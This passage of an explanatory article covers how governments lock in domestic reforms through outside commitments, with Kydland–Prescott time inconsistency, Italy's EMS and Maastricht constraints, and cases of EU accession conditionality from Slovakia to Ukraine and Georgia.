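# External anchoring of domestic reforms through EU membership and treaties

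## Why governments bind their successors through outside commitments

An external anchor is an obligation to other states, or to an international body, that makes a domestic reform harder to reverse. Governments have used the conditions for joining the European Union, trade agreements, investment treaties that let foreign companies claim compensation, and human rights treaties to protect reforms such as low tariffs, smaller budget deficits, privatisation and independent courts. External anchors are now also relevant to laws on human oversight of artificial intelligence, meaning people's ability to understand, monitor, overrule and stop an AI system, because a government that passes such a law cannot be sure that the next one will keep it.

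In a democracy, a new parliament can usually repeal by simple majority what the previous one passed, and people who must act on a reform know this. A company deciding whether to build a power station that will run for thirty years cares about the price rules in year fifteen as well as this year's. A civil servant with orders to set up a new regulator may move slowly if the opposition has promised to close it. Voters who give something up now for a benefit in ten years have reason to doubt that the benefit will arrive. These doubts do damage while the law is still in force, because companies hold back investment, the gains fail to appear, and the case for repeal grows stronger.

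A government can reverse a reform openly by repealing it. It can also do so less visibly, by leaving the reform on paper but making it ineffective in practice, for instance by underfunding the regulator or filling it with loyalists. "Reversal" here covers both.

### Time inconsistency

Such doubts would exist even if the same government stayed in office for ever. Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, which helped earn them the 2004 Nobel Prize. They described time inconsistency, in which a policy that a government prefers in advance stops being its best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

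Their simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose society is best off if nobody builds houses there. The government announces that it will never pay for dams and levees, and if people believed this they would live elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build houses, and the army engineers then build levees. The government makes no mistake at any step, yet it ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

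People decide what to do today partly by guessing what the government will do later. Once they have acted, a government that picks the best policy for the current situation ignores how expectations of that policy influenced their decisions. The plan that was best at the outset took that influence into account. The two policies are the same only if expectations do not affect what people do, or if what people do does not affect the result.

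Inflation is the case that made the argument famous. In the model that Kydland and Prescott used, unemployment depends on the gap between the inflation people expect and the inflation they get:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u is unemployment, u* its normal level, xᵉ expected inflation, x actual inflation and λ a positive constant. A government can push unemployment below u* only by producing more inflation than people expect. People who understand this temptation expect high inflation from the start, and their expectations settle at the level where the government would gain nothing from a further surprise. The country then has high inflation and the same unemployment it would have had with stable prices.

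This problem can arise even when rulers are neither shortsighted nor selfish. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs the entire future, but no mechanism makes later policymakers consider how their decisions affect earlier expectations. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem appears even in a society of identical households with no conflicts of interest. Real politics adds such conflicts, since a new government may want different things from its predecessor. Kydland and Prescott noted that a change of administration immediately alters expectations.

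A government may sign a treaty to bind itself so that people will trust it, much as someone signs a contract. It may also use the same treaty to bind opponents who could win the next election. That second use is morally different because it limits what voters can choose, and it needs a better justification than convenience.

### Locks at home and anchors abroad

Kydland and Prescott proposed domestic remedies. In one example, workers, who form the majority, adopt a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth. The workers gain because savers who feel safe save more, and the extra capital raises wages. Kydland and Prescott also suggested that the US Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, which would make day-to-day discretion nearly impossible. Constitutional supermajority rules, such as requiring two-thirds of a parliament to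 approve a change, are similar domestic remedies.

Domestic entrenchment means that more people must agree to reverse a reform, or that they must wait longer to do it. Its weakness is that everyone who must agree is inside the country. A party that wins two-thirds of the seats can undo what a two-thirds rule protects, and a government that has filled the constitutional court with its supporters may need fewer seats.

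An external anchor usually doesn't change the voting rule, so parliament can still repeal the law, but it cannot legislate away the reaction of other states, foreign investors or an international court. *The Value of Making Commitments Externally* (Tang and Wei, 2008) similarly argues that a government can reverse its unilateral reforms alone, but that reforms written into a treaty are much harder to undo. The anchor works only if outsiders notice the reversal and care enough to respond. The policy they insist on may also suit them better than it suits the country that signed.

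### Italy ties its hands

Italy made such a commitment in monetary policy when it joined the European Monetary System (EMS) in 1979. Its inflation had averaged over 15% a year between 1975 and 1979. EMS governments kept their currencies within agreed bands against one another and could change the central rates only with the other members' agreement, in a "realignment". Italy negotiated a band of 6% either side, wider than the other members' bands. *Tying Your Hands and Getting Stuck?* (Baccaro and D'Antoni, 2022) cites a detailed study of the decision, which found that the main purpose of joining was to weaken the trade unions and so force them to lower their wage claims.

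*The Advantage of Tying One's Hands* (Giavazzi and Pagano, 1988) argues that inflation-prone countries choose to join an exchange-rate system that punishes inflation because of that punishment. If Italian prices rise faster than German ones while the exchange rate stays fixed, Italian exporters lose business. The public knows the government wants to avoid this, and so expects less inflation.

In their model, c is the government's benefit from surprise inflation, a is its dislike of inflation as such, h is the value it places on competitive exports, and ρ is the rate at which it discounts the future. With a floating currency, inflation settles at c/a, which brings the government no benefit because everyone foresees it. With a permanently fixed exchange rate and stable prices abroad, inflation settles at (c − h/ρ)/a. Fixing the rate therefore lowers inflation by h/(aρ), a reduction that is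 larger the more the government values competitive exports and the more weight it gives to the future.

The discipline of membership depends on realignments being rare and on the government having no control over their size. It weakens as realignments become more frequent, and continuous realignment would be the same as floating. If the government can obtain a devaluation that offsets whatever inflation it has produced, the benefit of membership disappears.

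Italy in the 1980s met neither condition very well. Walsh (1999), in *Political bases of macroeconomic adjustment*, counted seven devaluations of the lira between 1981 and 1987. The central bank or a sympathetic minister asked for budget cuts alongside nearly every one, but the government agreed only in 1985, when news of a planned devaluation leaked and set off a currency crisis. In 1982 the treasury minister, Beniamino Andreatta, had to announce austerity measures in Brussels that his colleagues never carried out. The devaluations offset only part of the penalty. Giavazzi and Pagano calculated that Italian costs still rose 11% relative to German ones between 1978 and 1986. But inflation averaged 12.7% a year from 1980 to 1987, and budget deficits averaged 11.1% of national income.

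Italy's discipline over its currency came later and did not last. From 1988 to 1991 Italy devalued only once, slightly, and inflation fell by half, but the deficit barely changed. In September 1992 heavy selling of the lira forced it out of the exchange-rate mechanism. With the lira floating, Italian governments finally cut the deficit, from over 10% of national income in 1992 to a projected level below 3% in 1997.

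Walsh takes this sequence as evidence that tying hands failed. He prefers a domestic explanation, in which the Christian Democrats and Socialists, whose supporters depended on public spending, collapsed in a corruption scandal, and governments closer to exporting industry and its workers replaced them. His argument is strong against the exchange rate as an anchor but weaker against Italy's other anchor by then, the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which made a deficit of no more than 3% one of the tests for joining the single currency.

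Dyson and Featherstone (1996), in *Italy and EMU as a 'Vincolo Esterno'*, describe a small group of Italian treaty negotiators who believed that the country needed a *vincolo esterno*, an external constraint, to overcome the parties' hold on government. Guido Carli, treasury minister at the time, later called the treaty a golden opportunity to liberalise the economy without an open fight with the big parties. Walsh fairly objects that Italian negotiators opposed writing numerical limits into the treaty, and that Italy remained free to stay outside the single currency. Yet Walsh also accepts that the cost of exclusion from monetary union helps to explain when Italy adjusted, though not why it tightened monetary policy before the budget. The reasonable reading is that the threat of exclusion mattered once Italy had a governing coalition that wanted to avoid it.

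Italian growth fell from 2.4% a year in the 1980s to 0.1% in the 2000s, and Baccaro and D'Antoni judge that the external constraint contributed. They think better management within the constraint might have avoided the stagnation, but that the decline would probably have been less deep without it. Other economists blame too little liberalisation, and the dispute is not settled. An external commitment that works makes bad policies harder to reverse as well as good ones.

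### When does a government reverse?

A simple rule helps to compare cases as different as a currency peg and a human rights treaty. A government reverses a reform when

G > pS + L + D

G is what the government gains from the reversal. S is the present value of the penalty that outsiders might impose, so a penalty due in later years counts for less than the same penalty today. p is the government's estimate of the chance that the penalty will follow, which is the credibility of the threat. L is the immediate loss of markets or reputation, and D is the political damage at home.

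An invented example shows how demanding the rule is. L and D are zero, so only the formal penalty deters the government from reversing the reform. The government would gain 10 from reversal and pay a penalty of 4 a year. It looks four years ahead and discounts the future at 10% a year, so a payment of 4 due in one year is worth 3.6 now, and the same payment due in four years is worth 2.7.

| Penalty of 4 a year | Expected cost today | Against a gain of 10 |
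|---|---|---|
| Certain, starting in year one | 12.7 | Reform holds |
| Certain, starting in year two | 9.0 | Reform falls |
| Certain, starting in year three | 5.7 | Reform falls |
| Even odds, starting in year one | 6.3 | Reform falls |
| Certain, starting in year one, but the government looks only two years ahead | 6.9 | Reform falls |

The penalties add up to 16, well above the gain, but the reform survives only if the penalty is both prompt and very likely. Even if the penalty starts in year one, keeping the reform is the better choice only when the government thinks the penalty is at least 79% likely. A one-year delay is enough to make abandoning the reform the better choice, and international litigation often takes longer. An election two years away has a similar effect if ministers ignore costs that will fall on somebody else.

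In the example, the penalty at even odds falls short by 3.7, and a modest loss of investment or a moderately angry industry could make up the difference. The rule is rough. It treats the terms as separate, but they often move together, since investors may be scared off because a penalty looks likely. D can even be negative when a government wins votes by defying foreigners.

### How anchors act

Formal penalties are the most obvious channel, and they work through p and S. Tang and Wei give the standard examples. A country that breaks a World Trade Organization (WTO) promise may face trade sanctions under the WTO's dispute settlement procedure, and one that abandons an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme may lose the rest of its loan. p is often below one because somebody has to decide to impose the penalty.

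A government that reverses a reform may lose its place in a market or club that it values for other reasons. This can hurt sooner than a formal ruling, and investors can also leave before any ruling is made. Links of this kind gave the European Monetary System much of whatever strength it had. *Can the European Monetary System Be Copied Outside Europe?* (1988) argues that it cannot, because people believed the exchange-rate targets only insofar as the institutions of the European Economic Community depended on stable rates. Countries without such common institutions could copy the system's rules and still lack the reason for keeping them.

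Where national judges apply the outside rule directly, a company or citizen can also challenge a reversal in court, without persuading any foreign government to take an interest. If the judge sets the new law aside, the government has suffered the political damage of reversal and gained little of the benefit G. This protection depends on judges being free to rule against the government, so it is weakest when the government targets the courts themselves.

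The fourth channel is domestic groups that gain from the commitment and will defend it. Tang and Wei observe that a reforming government can use the benefits of an agreement, such as access to foreign markets or a loan, to win the support of groups that opposed the reform. *The Political Economy of Mexico's Entry to NAFTA* (Tornell and Esquivel 1995) argues that where entrenched elites exist, reform lasts only if new groups benefit from it and have the power to protect it. Italy fits this quite well, since in the early 1990s its industrialists argued for smaller deficits partly because they feared exclusion from the single currency. An outside commitment can therefore change what domestic groups ask for, which makes Walsh's domestic explanation and the theory of tied hands more compatible than they look. But such groups take time to form, so D may be close to zero in the first years after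 a reform.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

States keep most of their treaties, but this does not by itself show that treaties work. Yon Lupu, in a guest post for the *American Journal of Political Science*, writes that governments may obey international law because it changes their behaviour, or because they would have followed its requirements anyway. States tend to sign treaties that require what they already intend to do. In terms of the rule, a government with no wish to reverse its reform has a G close to zero, and the reform would stand without a treaty. Researchers who compare countries that signed with countries that did not will therefore attribute to the treaty an effect of the intentions behind the signature, which is known as the selection problem.

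Political scientists have debated whether treaties constrain states by studying Article VIII of the IMF's treaty, under which members agree not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that accepted the article generally complied with it. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) replied that a fair test must account for everything that leads a state to sign, including motives that researchers cannot observe directly. Once she accounted for these factors, the legal commitment seemed to have little effect of its own, and to screen for states already inclined to comply more than it constrained them.

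Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that treaties screen the states that join them, but denied that this is evidence against constraint, since a treaty can do both. They also objected to von Stein's statistical method, which rests on strong assumptions about how states' unobserved motives are distributed. Their point about screening is surely right logically, but how much constraint remains after the screening is a question of fact, and the answer can differ from one treaty to another.

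Tang and Wei studied developing countries that joined the WTO, or the trade agreement that preceded it, between 1990 and 2001. Until the end of 1994, many former colonies could join more or less by sending a letter, with no serious promises of reform. Other applicants had to negotiate for years and accept extensive conditions. If joining merely revealed good intentions, both groups might be expected to do about equally well afterwards. But 18 of the 25 countries that went through hard negotiations grew faster after joining than before, compared with 8 of the 17 that entered by the easy route. With so few countries, a gap of that size could be chance, but their fuller statistical analysis, which compares both groups with countries that did not join, points in the same direction.

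The long wait between applying to the WTO and joining it, a median of 71 months for countries that joined from 1995 to 2001, helps separate the effect of the commitment from that of a government's enthusiasm for reform. The effect of enthusiasm should show up around the time of application. Growth did rise two to four years after application and then faded, but it picked up again around the date of entry. That date often depended on when the last foreign government signed, which for China was Mexico, so it is less likely to reflect a change in the applicant's own attitude to reform. The benefit also appeared larger in countries with weak governance, as one would expect if the outside commitment was making up for that weakness.

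This is decent evidence that demanding commitments do more than reveal intentions, but it has limits. Fourteen of the 25 countries in the demanding group were former communist economies or others in transition to a market economy, and they differed from the former colonies in many other ways. More importantly, Tang and Wei measured growth and investment, not whether later governments tried to undo the reforms or what stopped them. The most informative cases for those questions are those in which a government that openly wanted a reversal took office while the obligation was still in force, because G was then plainly well above zero and there was a reversal for the anchor to prevent.

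## How the prospect of EU membership drives reform

EU membership is probably the largest reward that outsiders have offered for domestic reform. A new member gets full access to the EU's market, money from the common budget and a vote on EU law. Before joining, a country must rewrite much of its own law, and a government that undoes those changes can set back its bid to join. Political scientists use the term "conditionality" for making a reward, such as membership or money, depend on stated reforms.

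### From application to membership

At a summit in Copenhagen in June 1993, the leaders of the twelve member states agreed that the former communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe could join once they met certain conditions. These conditions, known as the Copenhagen criteria, still apply to every applicant. A country needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can withstand competition inside the EU. Finally, it must be able to take on the obligations of membership, which in practice means adopting the acquis, the whole body of EU law. The leaders added that the EU itself must be able to absorb new members, which no applicant can bring about on its own.

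Existing members can stop an applicant at many points in the procedure. After a country applies, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gives an opinion, and the member states decide unanimously whether to make the country a candidate. Candidate status does not guarantee membership or set a date for joining. The member states must agree unanimously again before negotiations open. In the negotiations, the candidate has to accept the acquis and can bargain mainly over timing and temporary exceptions.

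Accession talks cover 33 chapters, on subjects such as public procurement, the environment and the courts. The Commission compares the candidate's laws with the EU's, and the member states set benchmarks for opening and closing each chapter. Closure is provisional until the whole package is ready. The two sides then draft an accession treaty, which needs the consent of the European Parliament and ratification by the candidate and every member state. Ratification, by which a state that has signed a treaty agrees to be bound by it, can be a serious hurdle. France's constitution, for example, requires a referendum on new members unless a three-fifths majority in parliament decides otherwise.

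In 2019 France blocked the start of talks with Albania and North Macedonia and demanded a different negotiating method, which the EU adopted in 2020. The new method groups the negotiating chapters into six clusters, and members open each cluster as a whole. If every chapter needs one unanimous vote to open and another to close, a candidate faces at least 66 possible vetoes. Opening by cluster cuts that to 39. The "fundamentals" cluster, which includes the courts, basic rights and public procurement, opens first and closes last, and slow progress there delays the rest of the talks.

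The 2020 method also made it easier to reverse a candidate's progress toward membership. If a candidate abandons its reforms, the members can pause talks in some areas or suspend them entirely, reopen provisionally closed chapters, and reduce funding. They can therefore penalize a candidate well before the final decision on membership.

### The external incentives model

The best-known explanation of when the prospect of membership drives reform is Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's external incentives model. They proposed it in *Governance by conditionality* (2004), developed it in a 2005 book, and tested it on later cases in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017). The model treats accession as a bargain. The EU sets its conditions and offers a reward, and the candidate's government accepts if the reward is worth more to it than what it would lose by complying. If the government refuses,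 the EU usually just withholds the reward.

A government's willingness to reform depends first on the size and speed of the reward. Membership is a stronger incentive than an association agreement, money is stronger than praise, and an early reward is stronger than a distant one. Clear conditions also help, because a government that does not know exactly what the EU requires, or which conditions are indispensable, can delay, do too little or do the wrong thing.

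A candidate has to believe both the EU's promise to admit it if it reforms and the threat to keep it out if it doesn't, but making one more credible tends to make the other less so. The threat is credible when the EU can do without the candidate and the candidate has no good alternative. According to Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, the EU accounted for almost 75% of the Western Balkans' trade, while the region supplied about 1% of the EU's imports. China and Russia each had around 5% of the region's trade, so neither could easily offer a rival deal. But an EU that can do without a candidate also loses little by breaking its promise. As talks advance and the EU invests in a country, the promise becomes more credible and the threat less so.

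The remaining factor is how difficult the rules are to adopt at home. Governments resist conditions that could make them lose an election, a coalition partner or their control of the state. Groups with the power to block a reform make it harder to adopt, and a weak civil service may be unable to carry out what ministers have agreed. Adopting the rules can also benefit a government that wants the reform, because it can use the EU's demand to overcome opponents at home, much as Italy's treaty negotiators did with the Maastricht deficit rules.

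The model is a verbal one, but its core fits in a line. A government reforms when

B(q₁ − q₀)/(1 + r)ᵀ > C

B is the value of membership to the government, T is the number of years until the country joins, r is the discount rate and C is the cost of adopting the rules. q₁ is the government's estimate of its chance of joining if it reforms, and q₀ is its estimate if it does not. A credible promise makes q₁ high and a credible threat makes q₀ low. Only the gap between q₁ and q₀ gives the government a reason to reform. In the invented figures below, membership is worth 100, the discount rate is 10% and the reforms cost 30.

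| Situation | q₁ | q₀ | Years to entry | Value today of reforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm promise, firm threat | 90% | 10% | 5 | 50 |
| The same, but entry is distant | 90% | 10% | 15 | 19 |
| Doubtful promise | 30% | 10% | 5 | 12 |
| Doubtful threat | 90% | 60% | 5 | 19 |

A candidate government reforms only when it expects membership to depend on reform. A government that expects to join regardless has almost as little reason to accept painful conditions as one that expects never to join.

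A government makes the same calculation about undoing a reform while its country is still outside the EU. Once the country has joined, the EU can no longer withhold the reward of membership, so Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier were sceptical from the start that compliance would last after entry.

### Persuasion and imitation

Two other explanations do not rely on rewards. In social learning, a government adopts EU rules because it comes to see them as right, usually because it regards the EU as a community it belongs to. In lesson-drawing, a government is unhappy with how its own rules work, looks abroad for better ones and copies them. *EU Accession Norms and Incentives* (2019) points out that these processes can reinforce one another and the pull of material rewards. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier later admitted that they had treated lesson-drawing carelessly, since copying a rule because it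 works differs from copying it because respectable countries have it.

The distinction matters for whether reforms last, because a competition authority that ministers set up only to close a negotiating chapter is at risk once the chapter is closed. But the explanations are hard to tell apart in countries where the government, the voters and the EU all want the same thing, as in much of Central Europe in the 1990s. They can be told apart in cases where complying would have required the government to give up something it cared about.

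### What the comparisons found

The 2004 article and the 2005 book brought together an international team's case studies of how candidates in Central and Eastern Europe adopted EU rules in areas as different as civil service reform, environmental law and the movement of people. Before the EU offered membership, countries adopted its rules unevenly. Afterwards, conditionality became the main driver, and its effect varied with the credibility of the offer and the domestic burden of adopting the rules. For democracy and human rights, what the government itself stood to lose politically mattered most, while for technical rules the clarity of the conditions mattered more. Countries adopted rules through learning and imitation mainly where the EU had not made those rules a condition of membership.

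Case studies like these can trace a decision through a ministry and show who invoked Brussels and when. They provide weaker evidence of what would have happened without the prospect of membership, because the same countries were building democracies and markets for their own reasons in the same years. The effect of the EU's conditions was also uneven. *Conditionality and Compliance in the EU's Eastward Enlargement* (Hughes, Sasse and Gordon, 2004) examines the reform of regional government and notes a widespread perception that the EU held the power, strengthened by the lack of any alternative to membership. But EU law contained few rules on how a country should organise its regions, so the Commission had less to enforce.

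In *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood* (2008), Frank Schimmelfennig and Hanno Scholtz tested statistically whether democracy improved more where the EU had offered more in return for it. They studied 36 countries in Eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean from 1988 to 2004. A credible offer of membership was strongly associated with democratic improvement, even after they accounted for two other likely causes, economic development and exchange with democratic neighbours. Offers limited to partnership or cooperation had no reliable effect.

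The panel includes countries such as Morocco and Belarus, which had no realistic prospect of joining, providing a comparison that studies of candidates alone lack. Its weak point is again selection, since the EU made offers more readily to countries that were already democratizing, and controlling for income and contact probably removes only part of that difference. The finding that lesser rewards do little is perhaps more useful here than the size of the membership effect, since most other external anchors offer much less than membership.

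Later evidence from the Western Balkans and Turkey is less flattering to the EU, but it fits the model. In figures that Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier assembled, the region's scores for political freedom rose until 2009, stalled, and fell from 2013, while administrative effectiveness improved more steadily. The region's governments had more to reform than those in Central Europe and more to lose from independent courts, and the promise of membership had weakened. By autumn 2015, 51% of EU citizens opposed any further enlargement.

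Specific EU demands worked when a reward was close. The EU made the start of Croatia's membership talks depend on the arrest of General Ante Gotovina, a suspect whom many Croats saw as a hero, and Croatia cooperated with the war-crimes tribunal. In 2010, near the end of the talks, Croatia arrested Ivo Sanader, a former prime minister from the governing party. Serbia entered talks with Kosovo after the EU told it in 2011 that its path to membership would otherwise be blocked. These decisions were unwelcome to the leaders who made them, so persuasion is unlikely to explain them.

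### Slovakia before and after 1998

Slovakia's government did not reform even when the EU carried out its threat to exclude the country from membership talks. Vladimír Mečiar governed from 1994 to 1998 in coalition with a nationalist party and a small far-left party. His majority in parliament expelled a deputy who had left Mečiar's party, and refused to readmit him even after the Constitutional Court found that the expulsion had violated his rights. Investigators linked the secret service to the 1995 kidnapping of the president's son. The EU sent formal protests. In July 1997 the Commission judged that Slovakia alone among the ten post-communist applicants failed the political criteria for membership. That December, EU leaders left it out of the first group to begin negotiations.

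Mečiar did not change course. In the model, C was too high because he relied on the practices the EU wanted him to give up. No reward for the country, however large or certain, could make up for his loss of power.

In Slovakia's election of September 1998, Vladimír Mečiar's party narrowly came first with 27% of the vote, but four opposition parties won 93 of the 150 seats. The new government under Mikuláš Dzurinda included the Hungarian minority's party and passed a law on minority languages in 1999. Slovakia opened membership negotiations in February 2000, two years after the first group of candidates, and joined the EU with that group in May 2004.

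The EU's offer was much the same before and after the election, so the contrast is good evidence that what a government stands to lose politically at home decides how it responds. It is harder to say whether the EU also helped bring about the change of government. Milada Vachudova argued in *Europe Undivided* (2005) that the EU influenced illiberal rulers mainly through their opponents, who could tell voters that the country was being left behind and could unite around a programme of joining. That is plausible for Slovakia, but voters were also concerned about corruption and the economy, and Slovak civic groups ran a large campaign to raise turnout. Turnout reached 84%, but how much of that was due to the EU is unknown.

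### Turkey and the fading promise

Turkey applied for membership in 1987 and became a candidate in 1999. Over the next five years its parliament abolished the death penalty, allowed broadcasting in Kurdish and reduced the army's formal role in politics. The EU opened negotiations in October 2005, but the prospect of membership later faded.

By then Turks had good reasons to doubt the outcome. The EU's negotiating framework called the talks "open-ended" and allowed for permanent exceptions to the normal rights of members. Austria and France had announced referendums on Turkish entry. Between 2005 and 2010, 55% to 59% of EU citizens opposed it, and a majority opposed it even if Turkey met every condition, so reform could do little to raise q₁. Turkey also refused to extend its customs union with the EU to Cyprus, which had joined as a divided island in 2004, so the EU partly blocked the talks.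 By 2017, vetoes had frozen around half of the negotiating chapters.

Reform in Turkey continued for a time in some areas where it suited the government, or where officials had adopted European ways of working through expert networks, which gives some support to the rival explanations. From about 2010, Turkey moved backwards on reform. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier regard Turkey as the clearest case of EU influence declining as the prospect of membership became less credible.

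The timing fits, but the governing party's interest in reform changed in the same years. The AKP came to power in 2002 facing an army and a judiciary that regarded it as a threat to the secular state. European rules that weakened those institutions protected the party. Once the AKP was dominant, further checks on power would have constrained it. The party therefore had more to lose from complying as the promise of membership faded, and we cannot tell from Turkey alone which mattered more.

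Macedonia provides limited evidence that a credible prospect of EU membership drives reform. It was an eager reformer that became a candidate in 2005, but from 2009 Greece blocked the start of talks because of a dispute over the country's name. From 2010 Macedonia adopted EU rules more slowly, except for a short burst in 2012 and 2013, when a settlement of the dispute looked possible. The increased credibility of membership can explain this burst, whereas a change of government cannot, because Nikola Gruevski was prime minister throughout.

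The country later made a very large concession to advance its bid, changing its name to North Macedonia in 2019, but France vetoed its progress that year and Bulgaria did so in 2020. The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026) reported that the Commission, in its November 2026 review, noted that North Macedonia still had not passed constitutional amendments it had committed to. A government that has seen the conditions change after it met them may reasonably hesitate to make further concessions. In the same review, the Commission found that Turkey's talks were still at the standstill they reached in 2018.

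### Ukraine's nine days in July 2025

In 2015 Ukraine created two bodies to investigate and prosecute corruption among senior officials, the National Anti-Corruption Bureau and the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office. The IMF and the EU had made such institutions a condition for loans and for visa-free travel. On 22 July 2025 parliament passed a law that put both bodies under the control of the prosecutor general, whom the president and parliament choose. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it the same day.

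Crowds gathered in Kyiv and other cities that evening, in the first large protests against the government since Russia's full-scale invasion. EU officials expressed serious concern, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Zelensky for an explanation. Two days after signing the law, he sent parliament a new bill to undo it. On 31 July, 331 deputies voted to restore the agencies' independence and none voted against.

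This may not have been a success for accession conditions, because the membership incentive was unusually weak that month. Hungary was blocking the opening of every negotiating cluster, so Ukraine could not bring the next step closer by meeting the EU's demands. Financial pressure was more immediate, because Ukraine depended on foreign aid to pay for pensions, schools and salaries while it spent its own revenue on the war. On 25 July the Commission announced that it would hold back about €1.5 billion of a €4.5 billion payment. It attributed the cut to three earlier reforms that Ukraine had not completed, not to the new law, but the announcement probably added to the pressure.

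Protests and European criticism both reached Zelensky within hours, so the timing does not show which mattered more. A comparison with Georgia is more informative. In 2024, much larger crowds relative to the population and equally plain EU warnings failed to stop a law there, which shows that protest and European disapproval together are not enough when a government is prepared to bear them. Ukraine, however, depended on European money and weapons, and its president needed national unity in wartime. The protests probably explain why the retreat came so fast, and the dependence on Europe why it was complete. The two pressures also reinforced each other, because protesters could accuse the government of throwing away the country's European future, and European officials could point to Ukrainians making the same demand.

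However, the prospect of EU membership did not deter parliament from voting to curb these agencies, even though the EU's view of them was well known in Kyiv. Either the leadership misjudged the reaction or it thought Europe would overlook the matter during a war. The external commitment helped to repair the damage, but the repair also depended on citizens who protested within hours.

### Georgia turns away

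Georgia's government tried twice to pass a law obliging organisations that get more than a fifth of their funds from abroad to register as serving foreign interests. The ruling party, Georgian Dream, withdrew the first bill in March 2023 after a few days of protest. Georgia was then still waiting for candidate status, which the EU had given to Ukraine and Moldova the year before. It received the status in December 2023. The party brought the bill back in April 2024 and overrode the president's veto in May to make it law.

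This fits a government that behaves well when a reward is near and loses interest after receiving it. But a parliamentary election was due in October 2024, and a law that weakened organisations critical of the party was more useful to it in an election year. Either motive could explain the behaviour, and the evidence doesn't allow a firm choice between them.

The Commission had recommended candidate status on the understanding that Georgia would take nine further steps. The EU thus gave Georgia part of the reward before it had met the conditions, and had less to withhold afterwards. In 2024 EU leaders declared the accession process halted. Holding up accession was the EU's main threat, but that November the prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, said that Georgia itself would not seek to open accession talks until the end of 2028.

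Georgia's position has since worsened. In November 2026 the Commission found that Georgia was a candidate "in name only" and had still not taken the nine steps, according to The Messenger's *EU Says Georgia's Accession Process Remains 'De Facto Halted' Amid Democratic Backsliding* (2026). It also found that most opposition leaders face criminal charges, are in prison or have gone abroad, and that the authorities have asked the Constitutional Court to ban the main opposition parties. EU commissioner Marta Kos said that month that enlargement policy can no longer be the basis of relations with Georgia, according to a Ukrainian report, BlackSeaNews' *Грузія віддаляється від ЄС, а процес її вступу фактично зупинився* (2026).

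The consequences for the government have been modest by comparison. The EU suspended visa-free travel for holders of diplomatic and service passports and has warned that it could do the same for ordinary travellers. Meanwhile, the economy grew by 7.5%. In the rule for reversals, L was close to zero, and S was mainly a membership that the ruling party no longer seemed to want. Public support for joining the EU remains broad, but the opposition's leaders are in court or in exile, so it has little chance to do what Slovakia's opposition did in 1998.

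### Has the war weakened the conditions?

Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave the EU a strategic reason to enlarge. Salome Minesashvili, a political scientist at the University of Bremen, describes a "geopolitical turn" in which the EU granted candidate status with unprecedented speed to countries whose prospects had been uncertain. Ukraine applied four days after the invasion began and became a candidate in under four months, whereas Turkey had waited twelve years. Under the external incentives model, a more believable promise of membership should produce more reform. But if the EU needs a country for its own security, its threat to keep that country out becomes less believable, and the model does not establish which effect is generally stronger.

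Ukraine's progress in 2026 is compatible with either view. By October it had opened four of the six negotiating clusters. The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (2026) reported that the two countries had each opened 24 of the 33 chapters. In November the Commission judged that Ukraine had met the conditions for opening the remaining two clusters and that its anti-corruption bodies were working "overall independently and effectively". A year earlier, Ukrinform's *EC adopts Enlargement Package* (2025) quoted the Commission as warning that Ukraine would have to speed up its reforms, especially on the rule of law, to meet its own goal of finishing the talks by the end of 2028. The Commission has now proposed one-year roadmaps for the four most advanced candidates. Europa Press' *Moldavia toma ventaja sobre Ucrania en los planes de Bruselas* (2026)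 reported that these roadmaps put Moldova ahead of Ukraine.

A single member caused a good part of the delays, so they do not prove that the EU has kept its standards high. Hungary was the last country to hold up the two clusters that opened in October. It gave way after Ukraine passed a law guaranteeing education rights for national minorities, according to the Ukrainian report *ЕС открыл 2 и 3 кластеры для переговоров о вступлении Украины* (2026). Protection of minorities is one of the Copenhagen criteria, so this veto at least served a condition that applies to every candidate, unlike the dispute over Macedonia's name. The veto also worked, which suggests that Ukraine still believes it could be kept out.

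On balance, the war in Ukraine seems to have loosened the EU's conditions for the early stages of accession more than for the later ones. Granting candidate status required little of the EU, which gave it to Georgia too soon, and opening a cluster of negotiating chapters also commits the EU to rather little. The member states have yet to show whether they would refuse to close the fundamentals cluster for a country at war, and that decision will properly test their threat to withhold membership.

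Montenegro will complete the accession process first. It began talks in 2012, had provisionally closed 21 chapters by November 2026 and could close the rest by the end of the year if the member states agree. Its approaching entry has revived an old worry about what happens to reform once a country has joined and the incentive of membership is gone. In late October, according to headlines carried with The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026), member states began to discuss safeguard clauses for new accession treaties, particularly Montenegro's. These would let the EU keep some leverage over a country after it has joined.

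## How the EU enforces its rules on states that have joined

Once a country has joined the EU, the other members can no longer withhold membership, and the treaties contain no procedure for expelling it. Only penalties remain, and Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier note that even the heaviest of these harms a government far less than exclusion would have when the country was a candidate. In an early sign of what could follow, Romania's justice minister, Monica Macovei, had lost her job by the end of April 2007, after the country joined in January. She had led the anti-corruption campaign that helped it qualify for membership.

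### EU law in national courts

Under the EU doctrine of direct effect, people and companies can rely on a rule of EU law before their own national courts if the rule is clear and unconditional. The EU's Court of Justice established this in 1963, after the Dutch importer Van Gend en Loos challenged an increase in a customs duty from 3% to 8%. A year later the Court held that EU law takes precedence over conflicting national law. In 1978 it added that any national judge must set the conflicting law aside, without waiting for parliament or a constitutional court to act.

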